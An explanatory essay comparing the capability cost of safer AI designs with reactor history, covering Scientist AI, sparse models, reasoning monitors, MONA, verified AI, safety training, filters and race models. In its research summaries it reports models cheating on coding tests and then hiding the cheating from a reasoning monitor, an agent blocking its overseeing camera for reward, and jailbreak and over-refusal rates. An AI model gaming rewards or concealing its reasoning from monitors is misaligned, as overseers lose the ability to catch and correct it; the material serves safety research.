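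These six cases are hand-picked and mostly well known, so they can show how a policy might work but not how often policies do. A random sample of safety laws might include many that did little. Several policies were also adopted together, such as the double-hull requirement and the higher liability limits, so their effects are hard to separate.

| Case | Safety cost | Who bore the harm | Main policy | Time to adoption | Measured effect |
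|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Little from passive cooling; large first-plant costs | Mostly the public | US subsidies and early charges to customers; Chinese state orders | 21 years from the US programme to the first US plant; 11 years from order in China | Two US and four Chinese reactors running by 2024; too few reactor-years to measure safety |
| HTR-PM | About 30 times the core volume for the same heat | Mostly the public | State construction | 9 years from construction to grid | Passed cooling tests; 1% capacity factor in first two years; one larger successor approved |
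| Double-hulled tankers | More steel | Coastal communities and wildlife | Mandate with a phase-out date | 20 years or more | Spills 62% smaller in tanker accidents, 20% in barge accidents |
| Safer needles | Dearer, sometimes less convenient devices | Hospital workers | Mandate on employers | About 1 year, except in surgery | Injuries down about 38% |
| Rust in Android | Learning a new language | Phone users, and partly Google | None; company decision | About 5 years to overtake C++ in new code | Yearly memory-safety flaws down from 223 to under 50 |
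| Table saws with brakes | About $100 to make; up to $700 on a bench saw's price | Mostly users | Proposed mandate, withdrawn in 2025 | Still a minority after more than 20 years on sale | Over 7,000 activations without a severe injury; national total unchanged |

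## Which AI designs give up capability for safety, and how much?

AI developers have much less evidence for estimating how much capability a safer architecture would give up than shipowners in 1990 had for estimating the cost of a double hull. Researchers have measured the loss for some designs, mostly on small models or narrow tasks. For others, including the most ambitious one, no finished system exists to test.

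### AI without goals of its own

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own aims. Each service would do one bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. People could combine the services for bigger projects. The book offered a way of thinking about AI development more than a design, so it didn't estimate what users would lose.

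*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a powerful AI system with no goals, called "Scientist AI", that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Bengio and his colleagues hope it could help human scientists, check the actions of riskier AI agents, and help people work out how to build even more capable AI safely.

The Scientist AI is meant to avoid having goals that nobody intended. Developers first train a standard model to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie, scheme or fear death. They then reward it for answers that people like. Either step could teach a model to pursue aims of its own, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero is the Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to build the Scientist AI.

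The core of the design is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A standard language model also produces probabilities, but for the next word.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, LawZero would relabel the training data. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of computer programs would count as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim made by a particular person or organisation at a particular time. The Predictor would then have to infer from the rest of the evidence whether the claim was true, and training would not reward it for imitating the speaker.

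Second, the training would never reward the Predictor for anything that happens because of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict results correctly, and who could forecast a defeat and then play badly. To prevent this, LawZero would score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

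A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm is with and without the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the program would refuse.

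### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors up to 1,000 times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

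Those numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small, but they don't measure either. They argue that *R* is small because a serious plot would need many false reassurances that all fit together, which a randomly chosen Predictor would almost never produce. Training never rewards such a plot and could favour one only by accident, so they argue that *C* is small too.

One objection is that training might produce a goal-seeking process inside the network that could predict honestly almost all the time and lie only when a lie mattered. A few lies among billions of predictions would barely change the training score. Bengio and colleagues reply that a difficult plot would need either many such lies or very large ones. This is a reasonable answer for difficult plots, and they limit their result to those. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several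 Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of a Predictor.

LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in this design. Even if that is right, customers want more from AI than accuracy. A Predictor can't fix a program or book a flight unless someone adds code that lets it act, and the safety argument doesn't cover the system once that code is added. A chemist with a legitimate question about toxins might also get no answer.

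Building and running the system could also be expensive. The 2026 paper sets out what relabelling the data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method. The Predictor also wouldn't start from an existing language model, so LawZero couldn't reuse the costly training that other companies have already done. For harder questions, the system would average over several possible explanations, which takes more computing than producing a single answer. Nobody has quantified these costs.

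In 2025 Bengio and colleagues predicted that the Scientist AI would become safer as it got more computing power, because training would come closer to a single correct solution. That would be a major advantage over standard models, but it is still a prediction. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not settled on a product. Later that month the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and testing the Scientist AI's main components (LawZero, 2026), and in September Canada and Germany promised the project up to C$300 million. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction, and none of the papers on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI.

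LawZero's immediate aim is to build a tool that attaches to other companies' models and blocks harmful actions. Even a perfectly honest Predictor used this way would only be an added safeguard, because the agent it monitors could still have dangerous goals.

### Networks that people can read

Another approach is to build a model whose workings people can follow. A model's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. In a standard dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and each unit takes part in many unrelated calculations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which most weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections.

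After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 were left in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark.

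For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still perform it with all other units frozen at their average values. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the few units in a circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

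The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Understanding this let the researchers predict that a very long list would dilute the average, and they used this to make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability.

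Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If the computing for a dense model cost $100 million, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The increase is larger than the HTR-PM's thirtyfold penalty in core volume.

Better training methods and software could lower this penalty, partly because many units in the current models never do anything useful. But Gao and colleagues think fundamental constraints will keep sparse models from ever approaching the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out using the method to train a leading model. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

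The researchers suggest two more practical uses for sparse models. One is to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same patterns in stronger models. The other is to train a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception. In an early test, they changed the "quotation type" signal in a sparse model and translated the change into a dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other kind of quotation mark.

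The American start-up Guide Labs has tried a different readable design at a larger scale. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has eight billion weights and routes its predictions through concepts people can identify and adjust. The company says the model is about 90 percent as capable as comparable models. If so, the design gives up far less capability than sparse models do. But this is the developer's own summary figure, and identifying the concepts behind an answer explains less than tracing every step of the calculation.

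### Are standard models becoming easier to read?

Dense models may be easier to understand than most researchers thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Researchers at Anthropic found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

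If these findings hold up, sparse models have less of an advantage. Light water reactors narrowed the gap with their safer rivals in a similar way. But the connections in dense models may stay hard to interpret even where the neurons are clear. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models, though the dense models in that comparison were small.

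Anthropic has partly moved away from trying to understand its models completely. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitors on its commercial models, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

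### Thinking in words

Standard language models can already reason in readable text. They pass each word through a fixed number of layers, and if a problem takes more steps in a row than those layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives people a chance to see a model's plans, at least for hard tasks, but that the opportunity is fragile because new designs or training methods could end it.

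Monitoring a model's reasoning can make its misbehaviour much easier to catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested a monitor on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative therefore has to give up penalising it, which is one obvious way of improving a model's behaviour.

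A larger loss of capability may come from how little information words carry. If a model chooses from 100,000 words or word fragments, each one carries at most about 17 bits. An internal vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, could in principle carry 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model that passed such vectors from step to step might solve problems faster and better, but nobody could read its reasoning directly.

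Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) compared two versions of GPT-2, a small language model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. One version reasoned in words and the other in vectors.

| Test | Correct with words | Correct with vectors |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 43% | 34% |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 78% | 97% |

The vector version also needed fewer steps. On this evidence, keeping reasoning readable for safety sacrifices a lot of capability on one kind of problem and none on the other. The model was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform after the same change.

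OpenAI has studied a smaller trade that a developer could make with existing models. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar capability with better monitoring. The researchers call the extra computing the monitorability tax.

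The size of this tax depends on the models. The computing needed per word is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model a quarter as large that writes six times as many words uses 1.5 times as much computing. Users also have to wait for the extra words. Many customers could accept that, and a developer could use the slower option only for tasks where a hidden plan would do the most harm.

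### Rewarding one step at a time

A model can also learn to plan several steps ahead in ways its developers don't want. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, including early steps that set up a trick rewarded later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists systems that pursue only short-term rewards among the proposals for safer AI, because such systems may have less reason to gather resources or protect themselves.

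Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed one such method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model gets credit for a step only from its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of whether the step looks useful for the future, so later outcomes don't affect that credit.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that even a bad program would pass. The numbers below are invented to show how MONA changes the incentive.

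| First step | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write easy tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Write demanding tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In one experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. In another, an agent moved boxes while monitored by a camera that was supposed to end the task at the right moment. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and collect extra reward, but MONA did not.

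MONA therefore performed the intended tasks at least as well as the less safe design did. But the researchers had chosen tasks in which planning ahead led to cheating. In other tasks, the best plan may include an early step whose value the overseer can't see, like a chess sacrifice whose benefit appears 20 moves later. MONA would discourage such a step unless the overseer understood it. The resulting loss of capability could be small for routine office work and large for research, where people often want ideas they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Nobody has measured this loss on a leading commercial agent.

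### Proofs of safe behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove a system will stay within stated limits, or at least prove an upper bound on the chance that it won't. This requires a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI can affect, a precise description of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the proof.

For example, an AI might help run an electricity grid. Engineers would write equations for the power lines and generators, and specify that no line may carry more than its rated current. The AI could propose any plan, but the grid would follow a plan only if it came with a valid proof that it met the specification. If no proof arrived in time, a simpler and less efficient controller would take over.

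ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the tools for this and test them in areas such as energy, where the uses are narrower than a chatbot's. AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the proof may not be the hardest part. But the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world that the proof uses. A proof about the power grid doesn't cover a storm that the equations leave out, and nobody knows how to write equations for everything that might happen after a chatbot gives someone advice.

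Requiring an AI system to be verified as safe probably limits the range of tasks it can do. A verified system can do only what its engineers have modelled, and it has to reject good plans that it can't prove safe. Researchers could measure this loss for a grid controller by comparing its efficiency with that of an unrestricted one. Nobody has measured it for a general-purpose model, because nobody has built a verified one.

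### What safeguards on standard models cost

A safer architecture has to compete with a standard model that has safety training and filters. Safety training can itself reduce capability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax*, using a model that already reasoned well but answered about 60 percent of harmful requests. Training it on examples of immediate refusal cut that figure to below 1 percent, but also lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training it instead on examples of reasoning about safety before answering lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still answered about 31 percent of the harmful requests.

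More careful methods seem to reduce capability much less. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites one that lowered scores by under 1 percent on most tests, with exceptions in mathematics and programming, and another that kept scores within 1 percent. Both aim to change the model without affecting its other abilities. These studies used different models and tests from Huang and colleagues, so the figures don't measure progress over time, but they suggest that much of the 31-point loss came from the method and was avoidable.

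Young offers a geometric account of when the price is avoidable. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another makes it better at, say, mathematics. Safety training can move the point by a limited distance, *B*. If the angle between the two directions is α, the most safety a developer can gain for a given change in capability is

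ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the gain in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capabilities. With only one capability, τ is cos² α. A developer who wants no change in capability can still get a safety gain of B√(1 − τ).

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate τ | Capability lost for the largest safety gain | Safety gain with no capability lost |
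|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | None | 100% of *B* |
| 120° | 0.25 | 50% of *B* | 87% of *B* |
| 150° | 0.75 | 87% of *B* | 50% of *B* |
| 180° | 1 | 100% of *B* | None |

*Calculated from Young's formula for a single capability.*

The second row is encouraging because it shows that even when safety and capability conflict somewhat, a developer can get most of the safety without losing capability by choosing the direction of the change carefully. However, τ is the same whether safety and capability conflict or improve together, because squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees give the same tax rate, but at 60 degrees a push towards safety also improves capability. Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which capability falls almost one for one as safety rises. By the paper's formula, the two would rise together at that angle, and the hardest case is near 180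 degrees.

Young's other main result is that part of the tax should shrink as models grow. A small model has to pack many unrelated features into few dimensions, so some overlap by accident. The part of the tax rate caused by this overlap averages about *m*/*d*, where *m* is the number of unrelated capabilities and *d* is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities, it would average about 1 percent in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.25 percent in one with 16,000.

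The rest of the tax would remain at any model size because some abilities are useful for both good and harm. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry. This theory is plausible but comes without experiments. It assumes that safety and capability behave like straight lines in the model's internal space, and that training changes the model only slightly. To test it, Young proposes measuring the tax on each ability in small and large versions of the same model to see which taxes shrink.

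Filters leave the model unchanged, so their drawbacks are easier to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen questions and answers for help with things like chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

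A year later, Anthropic had cut the extra computing to about 1 percent, and the new filters refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. The newer system runs a check that takes very little computing on every conversation, and a more demanding check only on suspicious ones. For example, if the first check adds 0.5 percent to the computing and the second adds 25 percent, but only 2 percent of conversations need the second, the average increase is 0.5 + 0.02 × 25, or 1 percent.

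### Measured costs, expected costs and commercial use

| Design or safeguard | Measured cost | Expected but unmeasured cost | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | None yet | Can't act by itself; new data and training from scratch | None |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | May become unreadable at large sizes | None; small research models |
| Reasoning in words, not vectors | 19 points worse on logic puzzles, 9 points better on mathematics, in a small model | Could grow if vector reasoning improves | Widespread |
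| MONA | None on the intended tasks in small experiments | Loss of good plans that an overseer can't judge | None reported |
| Proofs of safe behaviour | None for general-purpose AI | Limited to what engineers can model | None for general-purpose AI |
| Safety training on standard models | From under 1 percent to about 31 points | Some loss that may never disappear | Widespread |
| Filters on standard models | 23.7 percent more computing, later about 1 percent | Better filters as attackers improve | In use at Anthropic |

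Readable reasoning is the only one of the safer designs in wide commercial use, and developers didn't adopt it mainly for safety. They train models to write out their steps because it makes the models better at hard problems. Rust spread at Google in a similar way, once programmers found that it also saved them work. But Rust's protection is part of the language, whereas developers could give up readable reasoning by having models reason in vectors instead of words as soon as that worked better.

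Filters can't replace the other designs, even though they give up little capability. A filter that recognises questions about nerve gas can stop a person from misusing a model, but it does little to reveal whether the model has learned an unintended goal, the hazard that Scientist AI and MONA are meant to remove. The closest alternatives to those designs are monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal activity, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

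## Does the reactor history predict that safer AI designs will lose?

The safer reactors of the 1980s had five commercial problems that could recur to some extent in AI. Light water reactors had a head start, the safer cores produced less power for their size, accidents mostly hurt people other than the buyer, nobody wanted to own the first plant, and conventional reactors kept getting safer. A sixth problem, that American utilities had stopped ordering reactors of any kind, doesn't apply because AI companies have plenty of customers. Competition between developers also matters much more in AI than competition between utilities did in nuclear power.

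### A head start in chips and software

Cowan's theory of lock-in closely resembles an idea in computing. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Training mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which requires many simple calculations at once, but the processors of the time passed all their data through a single channel to memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, could do these calculations in parallel, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise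 cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, fits GPUs unusually well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this advantage reinforces itself, because a design that trains efficiently attracts better software and more investment, which make it look like the only sensible choice. The paper adds that this does not prove any alternative was better. Cowan's case for the rivals of light-water reactors also did not prove that they were better.

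Hooker's example of a design that lost recently is the capsule network, which was meant to fix known weaknesses in image recognition. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, so experiments were slow for anyone trying to improve it.

Among the safer AI designs, weight-sparse models have the clearest hardware problem. A GPU normally multiplies the zeros as well, so a network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 can waste nearly all of the chip's work. Hooker thought in 2020 that the next few generations of chips or software would probably handle this kind of sparsity. Five years later, Gao and colleagues still listed it as difficult work to be done. Better chips alone would probably not make these models competitive, because part of their disadvantage seems to be fundamental.

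A head start in hardware does little harm to designs that change only how developers train or use a model. MONA trains an ordinary network, and ordinary networks already produce readable reasoning. Similarly, the AP-600 reactor used familiar fuel and got its licence, while PIUS and the gas-cooled MHTGR, which changed much more, did not.

### What happens when developers race?

An AI developer that chooses a slower, safer design might lose its customers to competitors, whereas a utility that bought a slower, safer reactor did not lose its customers to neighbouring utilities. Several economists and philosophers have modelled how this kind of competition affects safety.

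*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

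Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

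*s* = μ / *en*

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The paper also solves the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
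| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

More rivals and more hostility both raise the risk here. Less obviously, so does information about where each team stands, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

In the model, if each unit of safety slowed a team by only half as much, the score would become *c* − *s*/2 and the teams would choose twice as much safety. With five hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If safety slowed teams by only a fifth as much, every team would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

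The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, gives less reason for optimism about safety that sacrifices little performance. It assumes that developers can get more performance by accepting more risk, up to a technical limit, and that a more capable product earns more if nothing goes wrong. A safety breakthrough lets developers either keep the same performance at lower risk or build something more capable at the same risk, and competition pushes them toward more capability.

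For example, suppose the chance of disaster is half a percent per point of performance, and competition has settled at 40 points and a 20 percent risk. A breakthrough then halves the risk per point. At 40 points the risk would fall to 10 percent, but if rivals push each other to 80 points, it returns to 20 percent. If nobody can build anything above 60 points, the risk rises only to 15 percent. Developers who were already at the limit would keep the whole benefit, so safety research may help most where developers were already taking every risk they could. In some versions of the model, the breakthrough raises the total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

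The two models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues assume one fixed prize. A winning team gains nothing from extra capability, so it can only use the savings to be safer. The second model is more realistic on this point, because customers do pay more for better AI. The second model also gives intrinsic safety an advantage over cheaper safeguards. If a design removed some hazard at every level of performance, extra performance could not bring that hazard back, although developers could still take more risk with other hazards.

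Cheaper computing has similarly uncertain effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which the effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. LawZero predicts that its Scientist AI will become safer as it grows. If that is right, the effect of cheaper computing would be favourable for this design.

### Who bears the harm?

Utilities had little reason to pay for reactor safety because most of the harm from a meltdown would fall on other people. AI developers have the same weak incentive, and they are also racing each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two influences. The paper considers three labs that compete for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three have at stake, so each lab takes into account only part of the danger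 its own speed creates.

In Gan's main case, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The contest for leadership explains about 65 percent of that difference. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains about 44 percent. In both cases the rest comes from the danger each lab leaves out of its calculation.

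These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half their computing on research. The labs' joint interests also exclude everyone else's, so even the slower pace may be faster than the public would want. But the division matters for the comparison with reactors. Making a utility pay for all the harm from an accident would have removed most of its reason to ignore safety, but an AI developer in the same position would still fear losing to a rival.

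If a single lab adopts the slower pace in Gan's model, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. The developer of a safer but weaker design would be in that lab's position, and might find it hard to keep to the slower pace. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which faster development was riskier, and tested whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Players who fell behind took more risks.

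### How many months does safety cost?

Lost performance has to be measured differently in AI because the standard product improves so quickly. A safer model that is weaker than today's leader will usually reach that leader's current performance after some months of further progress, so the performance it gives up for safety can be expressed as a delay.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a safer design has a fraction *f* of the leader's horizon and improves at the same rate, then

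months behind = 3.6 × log₂(1/*f*)

| Safer design's horizon as a share of the leader's | Task length if the leader manages 27 hours | Months behind if horizons double every 3.6 months | Months behind if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 hours | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 13.5 hours | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 6.8 hours | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 hours | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| 1% | 16 minutes | 23.9 | 46.5 |

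The last column uses METR's older estimate of the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that discusses this estimate, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If progress slowed, the same shortfall would put the safer design more months behind, because it would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. An error of that size would change a one-year lag by about five weeks. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval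 of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safer model appeared to have half the leader's horizon, it might therefore be as capable as the leader or far less capable.

Equal ratios also don't always mean equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The table is more reliable for models with today's long horizons than for very weak models.

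A more serious problem is that these tasks may not resemble paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If Naam is right, a safer model with half the horizon on real work could be much more than 3.6 months behind.

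### What a lag costs the seller

METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some idea of what a buyer loses by using the weaker model. Researchers randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or a newer Claude model, Fable 5, and asked them to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

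If such a worker costs $100 an hour, the newer model is worth up to $360 more on that job. The older model's maker could give it away and still lose the customer, unless the newer one cost hundreds of dollars to use. On a five-minute task that both models nearly always get right, the buyer would lose almost nothing by using the older one. The maker of a safer model with half the leader's horizon would therefore do best to sell it for routine work.

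Even there, it would compete with older standard models. A safer model that is 3.6 months behind is about as capable as the standard model of 3.6 months ago. The older model's developer has already paid to train it and can sell it for little more than it costs to run. The safer model's developer can charge more only if buyers will pay for safety.

A developer with that lag might also never have the best model on the market. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, up from five. A 10 percent loss of horizon amounts to a two-week lag, which would hardly matter at that pace, and many customers take longer than two weeks to try a new model.

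### Why tools become agents

The best-known argument that safer AI will lose in the market concerns designs that advise people instead of acting. Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

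One is economic. A person who has to approve each step becomes the bottleneck as the machine gets faster. If approval takes a share *h* of the original time and the AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If human approval takes up 10 percent of a job's original time, an AI that works 10 times faster speeds up the job 5.3 times. An AI that works 100 times faster speeds it up 9.2 times, and no AI can speed it up more than 10 times. An agent that needs no approval doesn't have this limit. Keeping a person in charge therefore sacrifices more speed as AI improves, whereas the extra cost of a safer reactor depended on its size and how it was built.

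People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but Gwern writes that by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, even ones as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. It can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so a well-trained agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

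Much of the essay dates from 2018 or earlier, and its commercial prediction has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and METR's widely watched measure tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns about advanced AI, argues that labs build agents because their users want them. Many buyers who could have kept to chatbots that only give advice chose to let the software act.

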